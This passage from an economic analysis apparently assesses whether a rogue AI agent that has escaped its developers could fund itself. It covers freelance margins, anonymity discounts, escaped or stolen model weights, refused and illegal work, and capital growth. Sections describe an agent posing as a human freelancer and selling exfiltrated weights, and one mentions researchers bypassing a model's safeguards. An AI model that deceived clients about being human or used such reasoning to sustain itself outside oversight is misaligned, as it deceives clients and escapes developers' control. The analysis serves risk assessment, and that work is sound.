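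Escrow protects the payment but cannot undo a leak of confidential material. Code that passes every test may still contain a backdoor into the client's systems. The discount is therefore close to zero only when the tests are thorough, the material is not confidential, and the client can run the result safely. An anonymous seller might get nearly full price for a routine that sorts public weather data, but not for a change to a company's payroll software.

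A client with good tests can use an official product as easily as it can hire the agent. At $6 an attempt and a 40 percent chance of success each time, the client can keep running the product until an attempt passes. This takes almost no effort and costs an average of $15 if the attempts are independent. If the product fails every time, an agent with the same model will probably fail too.

When clients can check work cheaply, the agent also loses some of the surrounding work it could have charged for. Suppose an automatic test in the sales records example cut the discount from $20 to $2, but also cut the value of the work the client avoids from $30 to $5. The agent's margin would fall from $10 to $3. The reply therefore weakens the fourth premise but strengthens the first, that clients can buy the same capability from AI developers.

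Checkable work is more promising for an agent with some other advantage, such as its own copy of a frontier model. That agent could keep most of the $2.27 difference between the developer's price for a bug fix and the cost of running the model. It would have to find clients without spending several dollars per job on bids, perhaps through a site that automatically pays for any solution that passes.

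### Passing as a human freelancer

An agent could also pretend to be a person, and clients who believed it would compare its bid with human freelancers' prices. On the $44 bug fix, the agent's tokens, lost accounts and higher bidding costs would come to about $11, so it could charge half the usual price and still make $11. Human prices fell only slightly after AI arrived. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid on coding jobs was $113 before ChatGPT and $108 afterward.

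The agent would still look like a newcomer with no reviews, and it would have to pass identity checks designed for people. It would also compete with human freelancers who use the same models and can show a real passport. A client who discovered the deception might report the account or refuse to pay.

This disguise helps only on tasks that AI can do but for which clients still hire people. Clients might keep hiring people for these tasks for a while, out of habit or because they don't know what the products can do, and the number of such tasks may grow for a time whenever models improve faster than clients notice. But many clients have probably noticed already, given how far freelance spending fell in Stevens's payment records. Once a client starts giving a task to an official product, the client no longer posts that job, so the agent can't apply for it under any name.

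## Work in which the client pays for more than the model

Some clients still pay people for jobs that an official product could do for a few dollars. In the sales records example, someone has to find the files, explain what the columns mean and check the charts before they go to a customer. A seller who delivers finished charts saves the client this work (T in the margin formula) and can charge for it. Where competition keeps the price of the model's output near compute cost, the agent's profit comes mainly from this charge.

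### Why people pay for finished work

The simplest reason to pay a seller for work a product can do is that the client's time is worth more than the seller's. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour gives up $100 by spending 20 minutes on a job that a product does for $4. Paying someone $40 to handle the whole job saves money, even if the lawyer is better at using the product.

Skill matters too. A client who has never used a coding agent has to learn how to describe a task to it and how to spot its mistakes. If each job takes the client t worth of time, learning costs F once, and the client expects to have j similar jobs, the surrounding work on each job costs:

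T = t + F/j

Suppose learning takes five hours, worth $150. That comes to $3 a job for a client with 50 jobs, but the full $150 for a client with only one. A seller who does the same kind of job for many people also spreads the cost, so occasional clients gain most from hiring someone. But they rarely come back, so a rogue agent that serves them has to pay for a new round of bids before almost every sale.

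Other clients don't know that an AI product can do the job, so they may pay nearly as much as a freelancer would charge. But these clients probably can't judge the output very well either, which gives them a good reason to want a seller with a name and address.

Clients may also want someone to be responsible for the result. A company that orders a translation of a contract may expect the supplier to cover some of the loss an error causes, and an anonymous seller can't credibly promise that.

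### What a reseller does to the margin

Take a small job for which the official product costs $4. Using it would take up $20 of the client's time, so the do-it-yourself option costs $24 in all. The client wants a $10 discount for dealing with an anonymous seller, and the job costs the agent $6, including the computing it spends on the surrounding work. The agent can charge up to $14, and its margin is:

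M = 4 + 20 − 10 − 6 = $8

This assumes that the client would otherwise use the product personally. The client might instead go to a reseller, an identified business that uses official products to deliver finished work. A reseller could be a design agency, a start-up that has built an automated service on top of Claude, or a freelancer who runs the job through ChatGPT and tidies up the result.

Suppose a reseller offers the same finished work for $9, so the client's alternative to the agent costs $9 instead of $24. After the $10 discount, the most the client would pay the agent is −$1, so the client would turn the work down even if it were free. With a discount of only $2, the agent could charge $7 and keep $1.

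If R is the reseller's price, the formula becomes:

M = min(A + T, R) + Q − D − C

The table applies it to the same job, with a more expensive reseller added for comparison.

| Client's best alternative | What it costs the client | Anonymity discount | Most the agent can charge | Agent's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the product personally | $24 | $10 | $14 | $8 |
| A reseller charging $19 | $19 | $10 | $9 | $3 |
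| A reseller charging $9 | $9 | $10 | −$1 | No sale |
| A reseller charging $9 | $9 | $2 | $7 | $1 |

With a $10 discount, the agent makes money only if every reseller charges more than $16. In the sales records example, where the agent stood to make $10, a reseller charging less than $26 would put it out of business. Free computing wouldn't always help. If it cut the agent's cost on the small job from $6 to $2, the margin in the last row would rise to $5, but the agent would still make no sale in the row above.

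Resellers compete with one another as well as with the agent. Bertrand's reasoning therefore applies to finished work as it does to tokens, and competition pushes R toward what the reseller spends. That is A for the product plus some amount s for the surrounding work. If the agent's costs are the same, C is also A + s. When R is below A + T and the agent offers nothing extra, the margin is:

M = (A + s) − D − (A + s) = −D

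The result no longer depends on T. The earlier result, M = T − D, allowed for a profit on jobs with a lot of surrounding work, but competition from resellers eliminates that profit.

The agent could still compete if its costs were lower than a reseller's. A person who spends half an hour on the surrounding work, at $30 an hour, adds $15 to the $4 product, which gives the $19 price in the table. An agent that did the same work with $2 of computing would be much cheaper. However, a reseller can use the same models to automate that work, and if a step is hard to automate, the agent can't do it cheaply either.

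Very small jobs might be an exception. A business that has to cover staff, invoicing and taxes may refuse any job under $50. The client's only alternative to the agent would then be to do the work themselves, and the agent could still earn its $8. This seems unlikely to protect many of the agent's jobs, because plenty of individuals on freelance marketplaces accept small ones. Fiverr, for example, took its name from the $5 jobs it originally listed.

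### What Upwork and Fiverr reported in 2026

The two marketplaces' results give some idea of which finished work clients still buy from outsiders. Upwork (2026) reported on its third-quarter 2026 earnings call that clients spent $914 million through its site. Spending on work by freelancers with AI skills rose 55 percent from a year earlier, to $112 million. The company said clients wanted people to implement AI, fit it into their operations and get more value from it.

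Fiverr, where jobs are much smaller, lost about 25% of its buyers in a year, according to figures for the same quarter in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026).

| | Upwork | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $185.6 million, down 8% | $90.9 million, down 15.8% |
| Active clients | 763,000 in the previous quarter, down 4% | 2.4 million, down 25.8% |
| Yearly spending per client | $5,418, up 8% | $373, up 12.9% |
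| Large projects | Contracts of $100,000 or more up 7% | Projects of $1,000 or more made up 16% of order value, from 15% a quarter earlier |

The Upwork revenue figure comes from FinancialContent's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026), and the number of clients comes from PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*.

Work by AI-skilled freelancers grew 55 percent on Upwork, but it is a small part of spending on the site. Clients had spent $1.02 billion there a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026), so the total fell by about 10 percent. The AI work must have grown from roughly $72 million to $112 million, while everything else fell from about $948 million to $802 million, or 15 percent. The growth in AI work offset a little over a quarter of that loss. Some of the growth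 may also be relabeling, if freelancers already on the site added AI skills to their profiles.

Record spending per client is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average rises when the smallest spenders leave. Fiverr had 25.8 percent fewer buyers, each spending 12.9 percent more on average, so total spending fell by about 16 percent. The growing share of large projects has a similar problem. Buyers multiplied by spending per buyer fell by 7 to 10 percent from the second quarter to the third, depending on rounding, which would have raised the share of large projects from 15 to 16 percent even if their value hadn't grown.

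Other figures do show growth in large projects. Fiverr (2026) reported in July that 13 percent more clients had completed projects of $1,000 or more over the previous twelve months. The value of transactions over $1,000 grew by 22.8 percent in 2025, according to Fiverr's annual results. In the third quarter of 2026, large projects in programming and design were still growing by around 15 percent a year, although Edgeman reports that management said growth had slowed.

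The work that disappeared was mostly simple. CTech (2026) lists basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming as the main sources of Fiverr's decline. PYMNTS reported that Upwork had earlier judged about 10 percent of its volume to be especially exposed to automation, and that its chief executive told analysts in the summer that this part was shrinking faster than expected. Losing all of it would explain only about $100 million of the $146 million fall in work outside the AI category, so either AI was replacing more kinds of work than Upwork had counted, or clients were leaving for other reasons.

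One such reason is that fewer people were finding the sites, which both companies attribute to people increasingly asking an AI assistant where they once used a search engine. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, calls the change a fundamental upheaval in internet search, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026). A buyer who never reaches Fiverr hasn't necessarily replaced the freelancer with a model. The results combine the two effects, so they overstate direct replacement by an unknown amount.

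Kaufman explains the larger projects by saying that AI tools create a need for longer jobs that combine the tools with human expertise, workflow management and accountability. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reports that Fiverr's share price had already fallen 41 percent that year when he said this, so he had a strong incentive to reassure investors. His admission that AI was absorbing the simple jobs is more persuasive because it did not help the company. On the same day, Fiverr lowered its 2026 revenue forecast from a fall of 3 to 12 percent to a fall of 14 to 17 percent.

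### Which of these jobs an anonymous agent could do

The growing jobs involve a lot of surrounding work, but much of it is work that a client would not give to an unknown seller. For example, a company that wants a chatbot connected to its customer database would spend $1,500 of staff time doing this itself, so T is large. But the seller needs a password to the database. If hiring an anonymous seller adds a 1 percent chance of a breach that would cost $200,000, the discount D is $2,000 and the agent can't make a sale. T and D tend to rise together, because the access that lets a seller take over more of the work also lets it do more damage.

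The fast-growing AI work on Upwork probably includes many jobs like this, since fitting a model into a company's operations usually means connecting it to the company's systems. Lifted, Upwork's subsidiary for large companies, also offers direct employment, in which Upwork becomes the worker's legal employer on the client's behalf. A rogue agent cannot sign an employment contract or pay income tax. In November 2026 Upwork announced that it was buying WorkMotion, which does the same internationally as Lifted, and said it expected Lifted's volume to grow by more than 30 percent in 2026.

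Anonymous sellers will also find it hard to sell checking. A client who hires someone to check a set of accounts is paying to stop worrying about them. If the client doesn't trust the checker, they will look through the accounts again, so hiring the checker saves them no work or worry. On the $4 job with no reseller, a client who spent an extra 15 minutes checking the agent's work, at $20 an hour, would cut the agent's margin from $8 to $3.

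Meetings are perhaps less of an obstacle. An agent can discuss a brief by text message, which is enough for many freelance jobs. If a client insists on a video call, the agent could pay a person to attend it and sign the contract. But that person would then be a reseller who could buy the same work from an AI developer at the official price of $4, so the agent could not charge them more than that.

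Anonymity lowers the agent's pay least for jobs such as product descriptions, simple logos and short scripts, which are close to the categories that CTech lists as shrinking. The agent therefore can't get much of the growing work and is left with work that clients are learning to do themselves.

One exception is a set of illustrations for a game, which could cost more than $1,000 and require no access to anything, and the client can see whether the pictures are good. Large design projects of this kind were still growing at Fiverr. Judging by the Remote Labor Index, an agent running a model comparable to the best official products could probably do some of them. It would be bidding against freelancers who use the same model and have years of reviews. If they charged $400 and the client wanted a $100 discount to choose the agent instead, the agent could still earn up to $300, less its costs.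 It could easily afford a discount that would wipe out its earnings on a $9 sale, as long as human labor keeps the freelancers' price high.

Clients also still buy small jobs. Projects under $1,000 made up 84 percent of the value of Fiverr's orders, or roughly $750 million a year. One agent would need only a tiny share of that, so the price at which it can win jobs limits its earnings more than the number of jobs on offer does.

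### How long the margin lasts

Better products reduce the surrounding work. On the $4 job with no reseller, the agent breaks even when the client's time (T) is worth $12, because D + C − A = 10 + 6 − 4 = 12. If improvements cut the value of that time by a third, from $20 to about $13, the agent's margin falls from $8 to about $1. A second cut of the same size would leave the agent with a loss.

The marketplaces are already automating the first steps of a job. Fiverr has a tool called Mira that turns a client's rough brief into a defined project and suggests a freelancer. Edgeman reports that the typical order placed through it is five times as large as usual, and that first-time matches lead to about a quarter fewer cancellations. Mira may not be the cause, since clients with bigger and clearer projects may be more likely to use it. Still, the figures suggest that an identified company can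 sell help with specifying a task, a service a rogue agent might have charged for. Fiverr plans to extend the tool gradually in 2027 and eventually use it to manage orders too.

Clients can also reach both marketplaces from inside Claude and ChatGPT. Since August 2026, AI agents have been able to draft job posts on Upwork and search for freelancers without the client opening the site. Spending on work that began this way more than doubled in October, though Upwork did not give the amount. Another service, Upwork Now, lets an AI agent bring in a person who is online and ready to start.

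This arrangement is bad for a rogue agent. A client who starts in ChatGPT can try it first, and posts a job only for work that ChatGPT couldn't do or that the client didn't trust it with. An agent running the same model would often fail at those jobs too. On Upwork Now, customers specifically ask for a human expert.

New uses of AI benefit the agent by creating clients who need help. Spending on AI-related work on Upwork grew by 53 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to Quartr, and by 55 percent in the following year. If the two figures cover the same category, this spending more than doubled in two years and its growth did not slow, even as the products became much easier to use.

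The amount of such work depends on how quickly new uses appear and how long each one stays difficult. If five new uses appear every month and products take six months to make each one easy, clients need help with 30 at any time. If progress doubles both speeds, so that ten appear every month and each stays difficult for three months, the number is still 30. Faster AI progress therefore needn't eliminate the demand for help, but sellers have to keep learning new uses to meet it.

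An AI agent might be good at setting up new tools for clients. It could read a tool's documentation on the day of release and offer to set it up that evening, while a consulting firm might take weeks to train its staff. Until the first reseller arrived, the agent would compete only with clients doing the work themselves, and could charge for the full value of the work surrounding the tool.

That head start may be short, since resellers can have the same models read the same documentation. The anonymity discount is also probably at its highest then, because clients have the least to judge a seller by when nobody has reviews for setting up the new tool and few clients know what a good installation looks like. An agent could do best with a new tool that runs on the client's own computer, handles nothing private and clearly either works or doesn't. On the 2026 figures, though, most of the new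 spending is for other kinds of work. Upwork's clients are paying for help inside their own operations, where they have to give the seller access and so need to know who the seller is.

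## Capabilities and services that developers do not sell

In the earlier examples, Q was zero or near zero because a rogue agent running an ordinary model offers nothing that an official product lacks. Q would be larger if the agent ran a model that clients could not buy, or if it accepted jobs that official products decline. An agent with a copy of secret weights could also sell the weights themselves.

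### Models that most clients could not buy

In 2026 some of the most capable models were not on general sale. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but restricted access because it considered models of this class too dangerous to release (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations could use the model, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

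On June 9, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public at $10 and $50. It sold Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted customers. If a copy of Mythos Preview had escaped in April, it would have had about two months before ordinary clients could buy something comparable for most kinds of work.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1. Fortune (2026) reported a post by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirming that the controls had been lifted.

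Nobody could buy Fable 5 for 19 days. During that time, an escaped copy would have had an advantage only on jobs that the remaining products couldn't do. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic tested weaker models that were still on sale, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, those models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a reason to stress this result because it wanted its model back on the market, but if the result is right, Q for that work was zero even while Fable 5 was unavailable.

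### What a capability lead is worth

A client who can't buy the best model can try a weaker one and hire a person if it fails. As before, the expected cost is A + k + (1 − p)H, where p is the weaker model's chance of success, k the cost of checking and H a freelancer's price. If the client instead hires the agent, which charges P for an attempt and whose better model succeeds with probability p′, the expected cost is P + k + (1 − p′)H.

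The two are equal when P = A + (p′ − p)H, so the lead is worth:

Q = (p′ − p) × H

Suppose a copy of Fable 5.2 had escaped shortly before its release in November 2026. It completes 41.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, while Opus 5.5, the best model then on sale by that measure, completes 21.3 percent. Q would be about $127 per attempt at the average project price of $632.60 that Mazeika and colleagues recorded, and $40 at the median price of $200. This assumes that the projects only Fable 5.2 can do are as expensive as the rest, but they may be more or less expensive. Still, $127 is far more than the few dollars an agent could make on a bug fix, and it would cover a substantial anonymity discount.

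The lead could be worth much more on a large job. Anthropic reports that during early testing Fable 5 converted a codebase of 50 million lines at the payments company Stripe in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If the team had five engineers who each cost $15,000 a month, its work would have cost at least $150,000. An agent with the only copy of such a model could ask for nearly that much, unless a weaker model could do part of the job. But the agent would need access to the whole codebase, and a payments company is unlikely to give that to a seller it cannot identify.

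The price of this level of ability fell quickly even while developers controlled access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 percent less than Mythos Preview cost seven months earlier. By then, an agent that escaped with Mythos Preview in April would have been selling its work in competition with a better and much cheaper model.

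### How fast a lead fades

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly a model loses business once it stops improving. It reconstructs weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 for 358 paid model versions from 41 developers. Each version has fixed weights, so it can do the same work a year after release. Any loss of business must therefore come mainly from changes elsewhere, such as the release of better models.

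The researchers call a version "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth of available models when it entered the market. They tracked each version's share of revenue from its fourth week, to give customers time to adopt it. The median frontier version lost half its share within 12 weeks, three-quarters within 20 weeks, and 96 percent within a year.

Their explanation fits in one formula. If customers choose among models by ability and price, and prices stay the same, a version whose rivals keep improving loses share at the rate:

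θ × (1 − s) × g

Here s is the version's share, g is how fast the best models improve, and θ is how strongly customers respond to ability. Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74, which means that a model one standard deviation better than another gets about 15 times the share, other things being equal. The best models improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year. The formula predicts that a typical version with a small share will lose 94 percent of that share in a year, close to what the researchers measured.

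Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. The original developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely customers regard them as substitutes, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of it. The four-fifths figure depends on the assumption that a model's appeal stays constant once it is more than 26 weeks old. Raising that threshold to a year reduced the rivals' portion to 53 percent, though few models in the data were old enough for that test.

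A developer can respond to this by releasing a better model. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading companies, its lead shrinks by only about 40 to 50 percent a year, because the developer keeps improving too. An escaped copy is more like a single version of a model. It can get better tools and instructions, but its weights stay the same unless it can pay for more training. Frontier training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion, according to the estimates that Zhang and colleagues use.

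For a small seller, price matters more than market share. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of ability, speed and other features fell by 71 percent a year. Developers rarely cut the prices of existing models, so nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more for the money. The bug fix that costs $2.66 with Fable 5.2 would cost $1.57 for an agent with its own copy and four times Anthropic's serving costs. If the price of equally good work falls by 71 percent a year, it drops below $1.57 after about 22 weeks. An agent with Anthropic's costs of $0.39 could cover its costs for about a year and a half. Better software might lengthen both periods by reducing the agent's costs, but rising hardware rents would shorten them.

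### Where models lose business more slowly

The 96 percent loss is a loss of market share, and the market was growing extremely fast. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026. The median frontier version still on sale after a year had lost only 8 percent of its revenue in dollars. If the market had grown no faster than OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, that loss would have been 67 to 78 percent. An aging model can thus keep some customers for a long time, and an agent with a few GPUs wouldn't need many customers.

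OpenRouter's customers also switch unusually easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data and probably switch more slowly. This does little to help a rogue agent, because slow customers stay with their current supplier, and large companies are among the least likely to hire an anonymous seller.

The speed also depends on the type of work:

| Use | Part of classified tokens | Time for a frontier version's share to halve |
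|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline |

These figures are shares of the tokens within each use, not of revenue. Zhang and colleagues caution that translation customers keep adopting a new version for most of its first year, which hides the later decline, so an old model may be less safe in translation than the figures suggest. Slow adoption also hurts newcomers, because an agent with a better translation model might lose its lead before many clients notice the model.

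In programming, where a lead is worth most, a new frontier version typically became one of the ten most-used models in a coding application within a week of reaching OpenRouter. Versions in the top tenth arrived eleven times a year. Each would have competed with the agent for some jobs that previously had no competition, though not all of them could do everything an escaped model could.

### Selling the weights

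An agent with a valuable copy of a model might earn more by selling the copy than by working for clients. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine that a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion training a model, Alice, that escapes with its own weights. Alpha has far more money than Alice, but much of Alpha's value lies in the weights, which Alice now also has. Alice offers them to Beta, a rival that wants to enter the market.

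Xu and Shulman estimate what Beta would pay in three steps:

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| A monopoly on the model is worth 1 to 3 times its training cost | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Beta captures 10 to 50 percent of the market | $50 billion | $750 billion |

The stated range is $50 billion to $1.5 trillion, but the assumptions behind it give a maximum of $750 billion. Beta would reach $1.5 trillion only if it captured the whole market after competition had halved profits, or half the market with no fall in profits.

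The multiple of 1 to 3 assumes that competition among investors rules out much larger returns. If training a model promised 30 times its cost, investors would have paid for an earlier one, and their bidding would have driven up the price of chips and researchers until the return was modest. The range for Beta's share is wide because either side might have advantages. Alpha's customers might stay out of habit, courts might enforce Alpha's rights, and people might distrust a model that had escaped. Beta might operate in a country where Alpha can't sell, or already own robots or chip factories that make the model more useful.

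Ben Pace objected to the second assumption in a comment on the post. He argued that two competitors can undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production, so a second seller may destroy much more than half of the profits. Pace still expected the purchase to be worthwhile for Beta. Xu replied that he was unsure what happens when a monopoly ends. He agreed that perfect competition should in theory push the price to marginal cost, which is very low for software, and said he had looked briefly for data and found none.

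Anthropic's 85 percent gross margin in 2026 shows that a developer with several strong competitors can keep a large markup, but those competitors sell different models. Alpha and Beta would be selling the same model, like two companies hosting the same open-weight model, which makes Pace's objection more convincing. Prices could still stay high if neither company had enough hardware to serve every customer. If competition left 5 percent of the monopoly profits instead of half, the weights would be worth between $5 billion and $75 billion to Beta. Accepting Pace's objection therefore greatly reduces the estimate, but Alice would still have a fortune.

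Alice would also have trouble convincing Beta that it would be the only buyer. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so Alice could sell them to other companies after selling to Beta. The economist Ronald Coase described a related problem in 1972. A monopolist that sells something durable competes with its own future sales, and buyers who expect the price to fall will not pay the full price now. Each new buyer would also reduce Beta's profits, which gives Beta another reason not to pay full price.

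The figures are much smaller for models like those of 2026. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier version's lifetime revenue is 0.40 to 1.20 times its yearly revenue rate a month after launch. The multiple depends on how fast the market grows, and is 0.53 to 0.65 for growth close to that of the leading developers. If Beta expected to sell $1 billion a year of a model's output at that stage, with a 60 percent margin, the weights would be worth about $320 million to $390 million. A twelve-week delay in deploying the model would cost Beta roughly half of that value if the market weren't growing. But Beta might use the weights as a starting point for its own later models, which would keep some of their value for longer.

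Whatever Beta paid for the weights would not count as labor earnings, because Beta would be buying an asset, as it might buy a patent, and Alice would not have to do any work for Beta's customers. The main argument compares earnings with the price of AI work, so it doesn't directly limit what Alice can earn from the sale. Competition still affects the sale indirectly, because the weights are worth only the profit that Beta can make with them, and every rival model reduces that profit. An agent running an open-weight model has nothing to sell, since Beta can download the same weights for free. Once Beta put the model on the market, Alice would also have another identified competitor for any work Alice wanted to do itself.

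### Legal work that developers refuse

Developers don't let their products do some lawful work because they don't want to be associated with it or can't easily tell harmless customers from dangerous ones. A rogue agent could accept these jobs, but identified businesses can accept them too.

Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, some with few restrictions on what they write. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), it charges $0.20 per million tokens read for a less restricted general model and $0.50 for one that specializes in role-play. OpenAI charges $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna and $2 for GPT-6 Sol. Text that leading developers refuse to produce therefore costs about as much as other text from a small model.

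Clients with suitable hardware can also run such a model themselves. The security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, whose creators advertised them as free of guardrails. These models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. That figure overstates the number of users, because one person or program can download a model repeatedly. Still, anyone who wants an unrestricted open-weight model can get one without hiring an agent. For most refused work that is legal, Q is therefore close to zero.

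### Illegal work

Commenters on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* disagreed about whether competition would also limit what rogue agents could earn from illegal work. One suggested that legitimate companies could use AI to take up the easy ways of making money online, leaving little for rogue agents, but that these companies would never use up the criminal opportunities. The commenter who replied about economies of scale thought cartels and intelligence agencies would have the advantage in crime.

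Economists have a standard reason to expect higher margins in illegal markets. In 1986, Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that the price of illegal drugs mostly compensates dealers for the risk of prison and violence. Nobody can put a rogue agent in prison, so it could in principle accept a lower price than a human criminal and still profit. But it could lose its accounts and hardware, and it would have less power than a criminal gang to make customers pay.

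Recorded prices for illicit AI services show little sign of such a premium. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that services on underground marketplaces in 2023 cost $5 to $199, mostly for a month's access, compared with $399 for a conventional tool. In 2025 similar services typically cost €60 to €100 a month, according to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that one seller's plans in 2026 ran from free to $99 a month. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* found prices from free to $990 a month and described them as comparable to those of public models.

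Typical prices stayed at around $100 a month while the underlying models improved enormously, so the price of a given level of ability must have fallen steeply, as it did in the legal market. The Record reports that the sellers mostly adapt existing models, and ThreatDown found that criminals increasingly rent access to ordinary commercial ones. Both practices make it easy for new sellers to enter the market. The evidence is patchy because the samples are small and several sources are security companies with a commercial interest in the threat.

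Sellers can still make money, at least for a while. Lin and colleagues found that one service took in more than $28,000 in two months, slightly less than the $32,000 it would cost to rent the hardware for Kimi K2 over the same period, although the service ran on a much smaller model. The Record reported that the service shut down after a reporter identified its creator. Lin and colleagues also paid for access to three of the services they studied and never received it, so buyers had reason to be wary.

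Criminals themselves make much more. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) cites an estimate by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, that scammers took a record $17 billion in cryptocurrency. Operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. Larger operations may buy more tools, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

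Money that an agent took through fraud would not be labor earnings, and competition from official products would not limit it. An agent that worked for a fraudster would earn a wage, but the size of the fraud would not determine that wage, because the value of the finished job cancels out of the margin formula. A fraudster who can get the same help for $99 a month has no reason to pay an agent much more, even if the help brings in millions.

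Both commenters could therefore be right. Legitimate companies will not meet all the demand for illegal work, but competition among criminals can still keep the pay low. Garcia attributes much of the fraud to a Chinese-backed criminal network, which fits the view that established groups have the advantage. The agent's best chance would again be to have a model that those groups could not get.

### When developers start to serve refused work

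Some refused work becomes available later through official products. When Fable 5 first went on sale, it passed most questions about biology and chemistry, and many about computer security, to the weaker Opus 4.8. By November 2026, Anthropic had programs through which vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for the more capable versions. Approved customers pay the same for Mythos 5.2 as everyone else pays for Fable 5.2, so a rogue agent has no premium to undercut. Anthropic's model comparison also includes GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized OpenAI model, so the two companies may come to compete for these customers.

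The remaining customers can't pass the checks, don't want to apply, or object to Anthropic's default of keeping data from these models for 30 days. Some have legitimate reasons. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards to block some harmless requests, and the changes it made before restoring the model in July caused more false alarms in routine programming.

Even these customers usually get an answer from the weaker model, and fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions in June involved such a switch. An agent could charge them only for the difference between the two models' work, and only if it had a copy of the restricted model. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are catching up with the leading developers' products in computer security. Customers may therefore soon be able to download much of what such an agent would sell.

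## Whether thin margins would let a rogue agent survive or grow

A rogue agent may find a few kinds of work that pay slightly more than they cost. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent has to achieve. The easiest goal is to cover its running costs, which it could do for years without growing. A harder goal is to grow, ending each month with more money or computing than it had at the start. The hardest is to grow faster than AI developers do, since an agent could grow every year and still fall further behind them.

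### Covering running costs

Writing, surveys, affiliate marketing and other online odd jobs pay too little for most people to live on. Rohlf (2024) argues in *AI Replication* that such jobs could support a machine, which can work at all hours and may need only pennies per transaction. A single bug bounty, which a company pays for a report of a security flaw, can bring in tens of thousands of dollars. Rohlf expects that to cover several months of computing, depending on the workload.

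The number of jobs an agent needs each day is:

n = F / m

F is what the agent spends each day to stay in operation, whether or not it has work, and m is what it keeps from each job after paying that job's costs. The table sets F at either $15, the daily allowance in the OpenLife experiment, or $263, the rent on the four-GPU server described earlier.

| Kept from each job | To cover $15 a day | To cover $263 a day |
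|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 750 jobs a day | 13,150 jobs a day |
| $1 | 15 jobs a day | 263 jobs a day |
| $20,000 (a bug bounty) | One every 3.7 years | One every 76 days |

A model could easily do 750 tiny jobs a day, but the agent would have to find them. Bidding costs far more than 2 cents per job won, so these jobs would have to arrive automatically, perhaps through a website that charges for each file it processes. Claude Haiku 5.5 can handle a short coding session for about a cent, so the agent would struggle to make a 2-cent profit on anything smaller.

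Bounties pay much better, but usually only to whoever reports the flaw first. An agent with an ordinary model would have to report it before everyone else who runs the same model on the same code, including the company that wrote the code. Rohlf wrote before official products could do much of this work, and did not consider what clients could buy instead.

An agent can also survive by spending less. Rohlf notes that it would know exactly how long its resources would last, and could stretch them by accepting less accurate results. An agent that buys tokens could also stop almost entirely, keeping its files on a cheap server and running once a day to look for work. With $600, it would last 40 days at $15 a day but more than three years at 50 cents a day. It would need very few jobs to cover its costs, although it would miss most of those available.

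### How fast a small profit can grow

If the agent reinvests what it earns, its growth depends on how much it makes on each dollar and how soon it gets the dollar back:

growth per week ≈ (profit / cost) × (times a week the money comes back)

In the reseller example, the agent kept $1 on a job that cost it $6. If clients pay within a week and the agent spends everything on more jobs like this, its capital grows by a sixth each week. The time it takes to double is:

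ln 2 / ln(1 + 1/6) = 4.5 weeks

An agent that reinvests a profit of 1 percent a week takes about 70 weeks to double its capital. Faster payment can make up for a thin margin. An agent that earns 1 percent and gets its money back every day doubles its capital in 10 weeks, while one that earns one-sixth but waits four weeks for a marketplace to release the money takes 18 weeks.

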